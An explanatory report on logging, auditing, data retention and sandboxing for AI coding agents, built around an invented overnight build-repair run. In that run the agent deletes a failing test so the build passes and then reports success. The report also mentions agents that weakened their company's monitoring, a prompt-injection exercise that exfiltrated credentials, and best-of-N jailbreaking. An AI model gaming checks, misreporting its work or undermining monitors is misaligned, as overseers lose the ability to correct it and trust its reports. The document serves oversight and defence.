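Suppose the agent finishes the overnight job in six model calls and the harness trims nothing from the context. The company calls the agent `build-repair`, and `m1` stands for the model's name. The figures are invented.

| Span | Parent | Name | Start | Duration | Input tokens | Output tokens | Content, recorded only if the company opts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
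| 1 | None | `invoke_agent build-repair` | 0:00 | 7:05 | | | Request to fix the build |
| 2 | 1 | `chat m1` | 0:00 | 0:06 | 6,000 | 150 | Asks to run the build |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool shell` | 0:06 | 3:00 | | | Build fails at one test |
| 4 | 1 | `chat m1` | 3:06 | 0:08 | 8,550 | 200 | Asks to read the test |
| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool read_file` | 3:14 | 0:01 | | | Text of the test |
| 6 | 1 | `chat m1` | 3:15 | 0:20 | 11,750 | 600 | Decides that the test is out of date and asks to delete it |
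| 7 | 1 | `execute_tool shell` | 3:35 | 0:01 | | | Deletes the test |
| 8 | 1 | `chat m1` | 3:36 | 0:04 | 12,400 | 100 | Asks to run the build again |
| 9 | 1 | `execute_tool shell` | 3:40 | 3:10 | | | Build passes |
| 10 | 1 | `chat m1` | 6:50 | 0:05 | 12,800 | 100 | Asks to push the change |
| 11 | 1 | `execute_tool shell` | 6:55 | 0:05 | | | Pushes to a new branch |
| 12 | 1 | `chat m1` | 7:00 | 0:05 | 12,950 | 200 | Reports that the build passes |

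The trace shows clearly where the time went. The two builds took 370 of the 425 seconds and the six model calls took 48, so a faster model would barely shorten the run. The trace also records token use, which was 64,450 input tokens and 1,350 output tokens.

Without the last column, though, the colleague can't find the deletion. Span 7 would appear only as a shell command that took one second, and a command that corrected a line of code would look the same. The command's text is in `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, which the company would have had to switch on before the run.

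A reviewer can infer something about the context from the token counts, even when nobody has recorded the context itself. Each model call should receive the previous call's input and output plus the tool's result. Span 4 received 8,550 tokens, which is the sum of span 2's 6,000 input tokens, its 150 output tokens and 2,400 tokens of build output. If span 12 had received 5,000 tokens, a reviewer would know that the harness had shortened the history, but not what it had removed.

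All the model calls and tool calls are children of the agent span, so the parent links don't show which model call requested which command. In this run, the order makes it obvious. When a model requests several tools at once, a reviewer has to match the identifier on each tool span with the one in the model's output message, which is also opt-in content.

The trace also doesn't show who allowed the push. OpenTelemetry's official list of attributes, *Gen AI*, includes none for approvals. A company can add its own attribute or take the information from the harness's other records.

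### What providers return of the reasoning

The agent decided in span 6 that the test was out of date. A company that serves its own open-weight model has the full reasoning behind that decision, but a company that uses a closed model usually gets less.

Anthropic's interface returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to a summary with Claude 4 in 2025. The response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the harness sends back with later calls so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI doesn't return the raw reasoning of its closed models, but developers can ask for a summary and can also get an encrypted block that works much like Anthropic's. Google also offers summaries of Gemini's reasoning on request and returns encrypted "thought signatures" for the harness to pass back. The details differ between models and settings, so a company should check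 what its own logs contain before relying on them.

An encrypted block of reasoning in the session log is useful to the agent but not to a colleague reading the log, because only the provider can decrypt it. A summary of the reasoning is readable, but it is generated by a model, which determines what is left out. Even the full text of the reasoning may not accurately explain why the model acted as it did.

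The conventions include `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens`, which counts the tokens a model used for reasoning and helps a reviewer estimate how much of that reasoning is missing from the log. If span 6 used 450 reasoning tokens and the log holds a 40-token summary, the reviewer knows that most of the text is missing. The output total already includes the reasoning tokens, so adding the two would count them twice.

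Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder because, they argue, its form changes between models, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid storing it. This makes sense for a record meant to settle disputes between companies, which are usually about what happened and who authorised it. It's a worse choice for the company with the missing test, which knows what happened and wants to know why. That company could keep the reasoning in its own log and leave it out of whatever it shows to others.

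### Records from the harness and from the system

The harness is the natural place to record what an agent does because every tool call passes through it. According to OpenTelemetry, Codex exports log events and metrics for model requests, tool calls and sessions. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, the events include how long each tool call took, whether it succeeded, and each approval decision, with whether it came from a person or from the configuration. They also include the length of the user's prompt, but not its text unless an administrator turns that on.

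A harness records only what it handles, however. Other parts of the system have their own records, each with different gaps.

| Record | What it shows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool calls, approvals, and results returned to the model | Programs that a command starts, and actions that bypass the harness |
| Model gateway | The model that answered, tokens, delays and errors | Commands and file changes in the sandbox |
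| Operating system | Programs, the files they open and the connections they make | The request, the reasoning and the approval |
| Network | Destinations, times and amounts of data | The contents of encrypted traffic, and the tool call that caused it |

Suppose the build downloads a malicious library. During installation, the library starts a program that uploads the company's configuration files to an attacker's server. The harness records one shell call that lasted three minutes and ended normally. If the malicious program prints nothing, neither the model nor a reader of the harness's log has any sign of it. The operating system can record that the package manager started an unfamiliar program, which then opened the configuration files. The firewall can record a connection to an unknown address and 40 KB of outgoing data. Neither record shows why the build was running or who asked for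 it.

The gateway wouldn't help with this attack. Wang, whose company sells one, acknowledges that a gateway misses planning, retrieval and tool work that stay inside the application. A gateway is still a good place to count tokens and costs, because a company can do this for all its agents without changing each one.

Recording at the operating-system level doesn't depend on the agent's software to log its own actions. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of such a tool on 30 October. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs observe others from inside the core of the operating system, so nobody has to change the observed program's source code. But OpenTelemetry designed it mainly to measure services by their request rates, errors, delays and dependencies. A security team that wants a list of every file and program will also need a dedicated audit tool.

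To use these records together, the company has to know which entries belong to the same run. The simplest way is to give each run its own sandbox, so that every entry from that machine belongs to that run. If several agents share a machine, the harness can pass the trace's identifier to each command, but code inside the sandbox might drop or alter it. Matching entries by time alone works when one build is running but is unreliable when thirty are. For tools outside the sandbox, OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP allow the identifier to be sent with the request, so the ticket tracker's spans can join the agent's trace if both sides support it.

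OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had at times weakened the company's monitoring, so the recorder should run where the agent cannot access it. On an employee's laptop, where the agent may have the same rights as its user, each log entry should go to another machine as soon as the harness writes it. On a server, the log and the recording software should be outside the sandbox, under an account that the agent's credentials don't cover.

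### How a hash chain reveals changes

This protects the log from the agent, but an administrator could still rewrite it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable under certain conditions. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short number called a hash, or digest. For the functions in practical use, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

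h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the *i*th entry, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. In a toy example, h(0) is 0, each entry has a code number, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the code and keeps the last two digits. Someone later changes the second entry to hide the deletion.

| Entry | Original event | Code | Original hash | Forged event | Code | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
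| 1 | Build fails | 12 | 12 | Build fails | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Agent deletes the test | 45 | 29 | Agent edits a source file | 62 | 46 |
| 3 | Build passes | 30 | 33 | Build passes | 30 | 52 |
| 4 | Agent pushes the change | 71 | 02 | Agent pushes the change | 71 | 35 |

If the forger changes only the event, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 46 where the log has 29. If the forger also replaces that hash with 46, the third hash no longer matches, because 7 × 46 + 30 gives 52 and the log has 33. To hide one change, the forger therefore has to recalculate every later hash.

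Someone who controls the whole log can get around this, because a program can recalculate millions of hashes in seconds. The forged chain of 12, 46, 52 and 35 is as consistent as the original, so an auditor who receives only the forged log will find nothing wrong with it.

The auditor can detect the forgery if somebody other than the forger holds the original final hash. Suppose the company sent that hash, 02, to an outside auditor right after the run. The forged chain ends in 35, so the forger would have to find a false history that ends in 02. That is easy with two digits, but practically impossible with the 256-bit hashes of SHA-256. The auditor doesn't need to have seen the log beforehand, because the hash commits the company to the entire history up to that point.

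### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder on this principle and published its digests on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. Each event has eight fields:

- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that checked it, with their verdicts
- any human approval
- what ran
- what changed
- the material that the agent had consulted
- the versions of the software
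- for work that one agent handed to another, who asked whom

The recorder first converts each event into a fixed sequence of bytes, because otherwise two programs could write the same event's fields in different orders and get different hashes. It then links the events in a chain and groups them into batches, typically of a hundred. For each batch, it builds a Merkle tree by hashing the events in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. The recorder combines this root with the one from the previous batch and publishes the 32-byte result.

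The tree lets a company prove that one event is in a batch without disclosing the others. For a batch of a hundred, the proof needs seven hashes, or 224 bytes. The recorder can encrypt each event's content with a separate key, so a company could show an auditor the record of the test's deletion and nothing else from that night. If a court orders the company to hand over the key for the whole batch, the recipient can read all hundred events.

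To test the design, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions and checked which layer of protection detected the tampering.

| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and published digests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
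| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain's one miss in ten was the last event in the log, because each event stores the hash of the one before and no later event covers the last. The Merkle tree also covers the last event, but only if the original tree survives, and someone who controls the log could presumably rebuild the tree too. The results for published digests are therefore the ones that matter against a dishonest operator. They also apply to a company that shows different histories to its auditor and its customer, since both can compare what they received with the same public digest.

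The overhead is negligible for an agent. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing a batch took around 30 milliseconds. Replaying five real runs of a coding agent showed the same pattern, though they contained only 38 events.

At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing digests for 100,000 events in batches of a hundred would cost $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Until the recorder publishes a batch's digest, no outside copy protects that batch. At the researchers' assumed rate of one event per second, this leaves a window of 100 seconds. The build agent is much slower. If it makes a hundred tool calls in forty minutes, the first batch closes only as the run ends, and someone who breaks into the recorder before then could rewrite the record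 of the whole run. Batches of ten would cut the window to about four minutes and cost around two cents per run on the cheaper network.

Few companies need a blockchain for this. Its advantage is that two organisations in a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. For internal audits, the researchers think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough, and partners who agree on an auditor could use a timestamping service. The researchers didn't compare their system with these alternatives, so their evaluation shows that publishing digests works but not that it is worth the extra effort.

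The researchers also planted failures in artificial logs and searched for the causes. A text search of the plain log for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the structured fields returned only the correct one. This comparison favors the new system, because the researchers wrote both searches and the text pattern was very broad. But it supports giving approvals and safety checks their own fields, which a company can do without cryptography.

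The recorder's main limit is that it protects only the events that reach it. If the agent deletes the test by a route the recorder doesn't cover, the log will be incomplete even though every hash matches. The researchers suggest running the recording software on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is executing, though they haven't built this. For now, a company can compare the recorder's log with the operating system's. If the operating system logged a deletion that has no matching tool call, something bypassed the recorder.

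## How much to record, and who should hold the record

The colleague would be able to find out why the test disappeared from a full log of the overnight repair. But that log might also contain a customer's email address, part of the company's source code and a working password. The company therefore has to decide how much of each run to record, how long to keep the record and whose servers to keep it on.

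### The case for recording everything

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), makes auditability one of ten principles, meaning that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a run and afterwards.

The report divides the work between the agent's developer and its deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The developer builds the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. The reasoning should include how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the material it looked up influenced its decisions. The developer also gives users a way to see what the agent did for them. The deployer adapts the logging to the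 job, protects the logs from tampering and sets up alerts.

Recording rejected plans would help in the case of the missing test, where a log of commands would show only the deletion. Suppose the agent wrote that it could ask the test team, then rejected the idea because nobody would answer before morning. The company could fix that by giving the agent a way to leave a question and stop.

A full record also helps to assign responsibility. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point out that an agent's results often come from interactions among models, tools, policies and people. If an automatic reviewer allowed the deletion under a rule that an administrator wrote too broadly, the company should change the rule. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose recording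 the reasoning, the policy conditions and any human approval for each decision. In their example, an email agent's log includes a model's judgement that the condition for asking a person had been met, and the reason for that judgement. Such entries could reveal that an agent should have asked for approval but didn't. The example is an illustration, and Cheng and colleagues haven't tested whether such records improve investigations.

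Companies also need records because regulators may require them to explain how an agent made a decision, such as rejecting a job applicant. A company can't recreate the record later by rerunning the agent, because the same model may answer differently the second time.

However, the Singapore report gives logging duties to agent developers and deployers but none to the model developer, even though the model produces the reasoning and providers of closed models often return only a summary of it. A company could follow the report's guidance fully and still have no record of the rejected plans. Google's guidance, which Bengio and colleagues cite as an example, calls for intermediate reasoning only "where feasible". The influence of retrieved material is even harder to record. A log can show which page the agent read before it acted, but the model's account of how that page affected it may be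 wrong.

### The case for recording less

Agents incidentally collect other people's data. Anthropic explains that when its Claude Tag agent works in a Slack conversation, the transcript includes everyone's messages, even those from guests. If someone later deletes a message in Slack, the copy in the transcript remains. The build agent creates the same problem when it reads the ticket tracker. A customer's address from a bug report can end up in the log of a build repair, where someone handling a deletion request is unlikely to look.

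An agent's log also records the employee who uses the agent, showing when they worked, what they asked and often what they didn't understand. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores transcripts of local coding sessions for six years by default if customers can retrieve them through its Compliance API. A new manager in 2032 could still read a basic question that an engineer asked about the billing code this week. Customers can set a shorter period. They should also decide whether managers may use the transcripts in appraisals, and tell staff before recording starts.

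Google's guidance warns that the log can become a target too. An attacker would usually gain more by breaking into the log store than into a sandbox. The sandbox for one repair holds one repository and the credentials for that job, while a log store covering a year of repairs holds pieces of every repository the agent has worked on, along with any keys that builds printed.

### A log entry that contains a password

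Suppose the package registry rejects the agent's login, and the build tool prints the login details it used, including the password `marigold-77`. The harness records the build command and its output.

If the run takes six model calls and the harness trims nothing, the harness sends the first build's output, including the password, to the provider in each of the next five calls. If the company records content in its traces, the trace holds six copies of the password, one in the tool's result and five in the model's inputs.

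| Treatment | What the company keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The entry with a label in place of the password | The exact value, and any harmless text that the filter removes by mistake |
| Reference | A pointer to the output in a separate store | The whole output, once the separate store deletes it |
| Hash | A code that can confirm whether two outputs match | The ability to read the output |
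| Short retention | The full entry for, say, 30 days | The evidence for any problem discovered later |
| Restricted access | The full entry, for a few approved reviewers | Time, because the colleague has to ask one of them |

Redaction often relies on patterns. When a Claude Code user agrees to share a transcript as feedback, Anthropic removes known patterns of keys and tokens but uploads source code and file contents unchanged. A filter like that would recognise a key with a standard prefix but could miss a password like `marigold-77`, which could also be a server name. A company that knows its own passwords can search for their exact values instead, but this misses any password that a program encoded before printing it.

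The company also has to redact the output before the harness adds it to the context. If it redacts only the log, the provider still receives five copies. With early redaction, however, the model can no longer see a stray space in the password that might explain the failed login. A label such as `[registry password, version 3]` would recover some of the lost information by showing that the agent had used an old version.

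Hashes work better for long outputs than for short secrets. Anthropic briefly keeps hashes and token counts to diagnose caching problems, which lets it compare one request with the next without storing either. But somebody who steals the hash of a password can guess passwords until one matches. Eight lowercase letters allow 26⁸ combinations, about 209 billion, which can all be tried in 21 seconds at ten billion guesses a second. The password `marigold-77` is longer, but guessing programs try a word followed by two digits early. A keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key, prevents this guessing as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

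Deletion can also conflict with tamper evidence. If the company finds the password a week later and removes the entry, the hash chain will fail verification, as it would after tampering. To avoid this, the company can encrypt each entry's content with a separate key and build the chain from the encrypted version. Destroying the bad entry's key then makes its text unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The company has to set this up before the first run.

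None of these measures makes the password safe to use again, so the company has to change it. For the build agent, a sensible default would be to redact secrets before they reach the model, keep actions, approvals and effects for at least a year, and keep full outputs and reasoning in a restricted store for about three months. Someone who notices the missing test the next morning can then read the full record, while after six months they can still find the deletion and who approved it, but not the agent's reasons.

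### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and in evaluating workers. An agent that repairs builds is almost certainly not high-risk, but a model that reads the agent's logs to rate the engineers' performance could be.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system after its release. The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results.

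Article 12 doesn't mention reasoning, rejected plans or tamper evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Article 12 clearly requires automatic logs, but a company would have to infer the other two requirements from the article's general purposes. The duty to provide evidence to a regulator is therefore a weaker argument for recording everything than their report suggests.

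Two other articles of the Act cover retention. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control". A provider is the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service, which may not be the company that serves the model. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, according to the appliedAI Institute.

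Model providers usually keep requests for less than six months. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the standard limit for its API. A company that runs its own hiring agent and needs six months of records therefore has to keep its own log rather than rely on Anthropic's copy.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring agents, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The amendment left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. A system already on the market by its date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Developers change agents often, so many agents will probably lose this exemption soon.

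The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 19 of the AI Act applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise. The July amendment also restates that the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, with narrow exceptions. A company therefore can't use the AI Act to justify keeping every applicant's CV in an agent's log indefinitely. It could instead log a reference to the CV, so that deleting the original from the recruitment system removes the text from the agent's record too.

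Chinese guidance mentions agent logs more directly. Bengio and colleagues report that security recommendations for OpenClaw from CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, include a "complete operational log audit mechanism". Unlike the European rule, this advice isn't limited to high-risk uses, so it would apply to an OpenClaw agent that repairs builds. A broader framework from a Chinese standards committee calls for operators of large-model services to log system and user activity.

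### Who should hold the record

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) raised this question before most companies had agents. It proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and warned that collecting this information centrally could harm privacy and concentrate power.

The most visible progress since then has been in identifying agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that websites can check where they came from, and Chinese guidance from 2026 calls for a central register of agents. Logging tools have also improved, but there is still no agreement on who should hold the logs.

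In practice, customers' control over the record often depends on the product. Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps the stored state of its hosted agents until the customer deletes it. By contrast, a Cursor representative said in *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a June 2026 thread on the coding tool's forum, that customers could archive their cloud agents' sessions but not delete them.

The retention period a company sets for employees' chats with Claude doesn't apply to hosted agents, though an administrator might expect it to. Zero-data-retention agreements don't cover hosted agents either, and Anthropic's API still lets customers with such an agreement run them. A developer could therefore start a hosted agent on confidential code without any warning that Anthropic will store the transcript.

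Self-hosting gives the organisation control of the log, but it doesn't automatically delete anything. Vonk found that Anthropic's self-hosted server never deletes a session for being old. A company that moves the build agent in-house and writes no deletion policy will keep every transcript indefinitely, just as it would have with the hosted service.

Even when an organisation holds the log itself, a model provider that retains requests also has most of it, because the harness resends the history with each call.

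#### Why providers want to keep data

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one of them, best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and waits for one to work. Suppose a filter stops 99.5% of such attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

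1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

A filter that judges each request separately would therefore usually miss the attempt, which would be obvious to anyone who could see all 300 requests together.

A customer could find that pattern in its own log if all the requests came from one account. The provider's advantage is greatest when an attacker uses stolen accounts at thirty companies and sends ten requests from each. No single company would see more than ten of the requests, but the provider could connect all 300. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved stolen customer credentials.

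The organisation's claim to confidentiality is also strong. Banks and law firms often have rules about who may see unpublished financial information or privileged documents, and their own reviewers have clearance that the provider's staff lack. The company with the broken build has similar reason for caution because its agent's requests may describe unfixed security flaws. A provider that stores such requests from thousands of customers is a very attractive target for attackers.

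By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations it retains. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. But Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention, so the contents of a routine build repair could stay on its servers for that long if a classifier wrongly flagged them.

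#### Monitoring without handing over the record

OpenAI responded to the same problem in August with Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays in storage the customer controls, and automated systems examine related interactions together. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

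Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes support from the security chief of Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped shape the system. His support is good evidence that the design meets large banks' needs, but it doesn't show how much misuse the system detects.

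Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30-day retention as the default, including for Claude Fable 5.2, which it added in November. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal work, but only until the new system reaches them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* described the change as a reversal, and its headline overstates what changed.

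Both designs give up some ability to catch misuse. Anthropic's flags go to the customer, even when the customer is the wrongdoer. Restricting the system to eligible customers reduces this risk, and OpenAI's version handles it somewhat better because OpenAI still learns the type of activity and can act on it. But because OpenAI learns only the type, it can also restrict a legitimate security team, which may then have to share the confidential material to appeal. Neither announcement explains how the automated systems would link the parts of an attack spread across thirty companies when each company stores its own data.

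OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for specific models, with written notice. In some cases, the content then goes into encrypted logs that staff don't normally review. In others, where OpenAI is investigating or trying to prevent a severe risk, staff may read what its classifiers flag. OpenAI lists its hosted agents as ineligible for either zero retention or the encrypted logs, so a company that wants either protection has to run the harness itself.

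The providers' safety argument supports holding model requests for a limited period, but not keeping complete agent transcripts indefinitely, since Anthropic considers 30 days enough for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes hosted sessions that store their history and can resume after a pause, but a build repair doesn't need to be resumed once it is finished.

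The company with the broken build can therefore reasonably hold the full record itself. If it runs its own harness and has a zero-data-retention agreement, it can choose a model such as Claude Opus 5.5, which isn't on Anthropic's list of Covered Models. If it uses the hosted service, it can export each log and then delete the session from Anthropic's servers. The exported copy follows the retention rules of the system that receives it, so the company has to set a deletion date there too.

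## What crosses the organisation's boundary, and what isolation prevents

"Self-hosted" accurately describes where the programs run and where the records are stored, but a remote model still has to receive the text it works on.

### Where the build agent's data goes

The table shows where each kind of data goes during the overnight repair. The three columns with a remote model describe Anthropic's services.

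| Data | Provider runs everything | Organisation runs the sandbox | Organisation runs everything except the model | Organisation runs the model too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Provider | Provider | Provider | Stays inside |
| Files the agent reads | Provider | Provider | Provider | Stay inside |
| Files the agent never opens | Provider | Stay inside | Stay inside | Stay inside |
| Command output | Provider | Provider | Provider | Stays inside |
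| Credentials | Provider | Provider's vault for MCP tools, otherwise inside | Stay inside | Stay inside |
| Session log | Provider | Provider | Stays inside, but model requests carry its contents to the provider | Stays inside |
| Identifiers | Provider | Provider | Three go with each request to the Claude API | Stay inside |

With a remote model, every file the agent reads reaches the provider, regardless of who owns the sandbox, harness and log. Vonk points out that an allowlist limits where the agent can go but not what reaches the model. Vonk also notes that Anthropic's headline places the agents "inside your security perimeter", although its documentation shows that every model call leaves it. Anthropic's announcement does say that model requests leave the perimeter, so the headline should mislead only buyers who read no further.

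Running the sandbox mainly protects the files that the agent never opens. Suppose the repository has 20,000 files and each repair opens 40 of them. One repair sends the provider 0.2% of the files. If every repair opened a random 40, then after 200 repairs the provider would have received this share of the repository at least once:

1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

Builds tend to break in the same few places, so the real share would probably be lower, but those are also the places where the company is writing new code. The agent can also send parts of files it hasn't opened, because a search across the repository returns every matching line. If a directory must never reach the provider, the company should leave it out of the sandbox. Anthropic advises customers to mount only the directories their tools require, to limit damage.

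Anthropic also uses "self-hosted" for products with different data flows. One of them runs Claude Code sessions on a company's own machines. Repository copies and build outputs stay there, but Anthropic receives the session content. According to the product's documentation, this is true even if the company sends its model requests to Amazon or Google, so if it uses Amazon's cloud, both Amazon and Anthropic receive data. Organisations with zero data retention can't use this product. With self-hosted Managed Agents, by contrast, the server contacts Anthropic only if the company has chosen the Claude API.

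Running the model in-house keeps model requests inside the organisation, but the agent's other traffic can still leave. If the company keeps its repository on GitHub, an outside supplier already has the code and also receives the agent's fix. A web search sends its query to the search engine's operator, and the query may include an error message containing the name of an internal server.

### Three identifiers

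Self-hosted Managed Agents attaches a session identifier, an agent identifier and an environment identifier to each request it sends to the Claude API. According to Vonk, they hold no names or content, but each encodes when the customer's server created it. Anthropic can use them to attribute usage, and no setting turns them off.

For the build agent, the identifiers would let Anthropic count the repairs and see when each one started. If the agent only repairs builds, they would also show how often the company's build breaks. Anthropic receives the error messages anyway, so the identifiers reveal little extra while it still has the content. A company with a zero-data-retention agreement has more reason to ask whether Anthropic keeps the identifiers after the content is gone.

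The server doesn't send them when the company uses Amazon, Google or Microsoft. However, KIberblick explains that `inference_geo`, the setting for where Anthropic processes a request, works only with the Claude API. A European company that buys Claude through a cloud provider has to control the location by choosing a region with that provider.

Vonk's account comes from the documentation, so a company with access to the beta should check what the server really sends. It could do this in an afternoon by running one repair through a logging proxy and listing every destination and header.

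### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

The data-flow table is accurate only if data leaves solely by the intended routes. A malicious library or a mistaken agent could try to send data out another way, and the sandbox has to block such attempts.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends setting hard limits on the agent's environment before relying on the model's judgement. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like routine setup work, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 attempts. All 25 used the same prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate for such attacks. The model had little reason for suspicion, because the instruction came from its user. Blocking the connection or keeping the credentials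 file out of the sandbox would have prevented the theft regardless of how the model interpreted the request.

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important part they may share is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. Programs use system calls to access these through the kernel. If sandboxed programs use the host's kernel, a flaw in it may let a program escape the sandbox.

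| Kind of isolation | What it shares with the host | Cost in speed | Cost in upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and all files and programs that the rules leave visible | Very low | Separate rules for each operating system |
| Container | The kernel | Start-up time | An image to build and patch |
| Container with a user-space kernel | The kernel, through a much smaller set of system calls | Start-up time and slower system calls | An image, and workarounds for programs that the substitute kernel doesn't support |
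| Small virtual machine | The hardware, and the hypervisor that divides it between machines | Boot time and reserved memory | An image, a second kernel to patch, and separate monitoring |

Claude Code restricts commands using operating-system tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can read files, but can write only inside the workspace and have no network access by default. Because commands within those limits need no approval, permission prompts fell by 84%. The weak point is a program outside the sandbox that decides, for each command, whether to apply the restrictions. A persuasive injection or a tired user can cause a command to run without them.

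The restrictions also don't prevent anything that happens before they take effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a command from a repository's settings file at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading such files until the user has answered.

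A container gives programs their own view of the files, processes and network, but their system calls still go to the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source program from Google, runs between the container and the kernel, without the kernel's privileges. It handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the kernel, so an attacker has to break gVisor before attacking the kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service, and Pluto Security, a security company, reports that the hosted version of Managed Agents uses it too.

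The extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls. If a three-minute build makes ten million of them, one after another, and gVisor adds two microseconds to each, the build takes 20 seconds longer, or about 11%. Builds open thousands of small files, so they slow down more than programs that mostly calculate.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. Anthropic chose one for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because it didn't expect the typical user to be able to judge shell commands. The machine can access only the folders that the user or an administrator shares with it. At first the agent loop also ran inside the machine, so Cowork stopped working entirely when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, much as its hosted service separates the harness from the sandbox.

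Virtual machines also hide the agent from the company's own security software, which runs on the host and detects one large process but can't inspect the programs inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork, but it concedes that reading them afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that runs its build agent in a virtual machine should install a recorder inside the machine, because otherwise it loses the operating-system record that would expose a malicious library.

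For an overnight build on a shared server, a user-space kernel or a small virtual machine is worth the overhead, because the build runs code written by strangers and nobody is waiting for it. On a developer's laptop, operating-system restrictions are a reasonable compromise. Anthropic gives no escape rates for the different kinds of isolation, so this ranking is based on how they work, not on measurements. The standard isolation software held in all three of Anthropic's products, while components Anthropic had built itself failed. This suggests that the choice between well-tested isolation tools is not the main source of danger.

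### Why an allowed destination is still a risk

An agent in an isolated sandbox with an open internet connection can still send out any data in the sandbox. Companies usually restrict the connection with an allowlist, a list of the sites the sandbox may reach. To enforce it, the company removes the sandbox's direct route to the internet and leaves only a route to a proxy, which checks the host name in each request against the list. A list of forbidden sites would require the company to predict every harmful destination. If an allowlist omits a site the agent needs, such as a package registry, the build fails until someone adds it.

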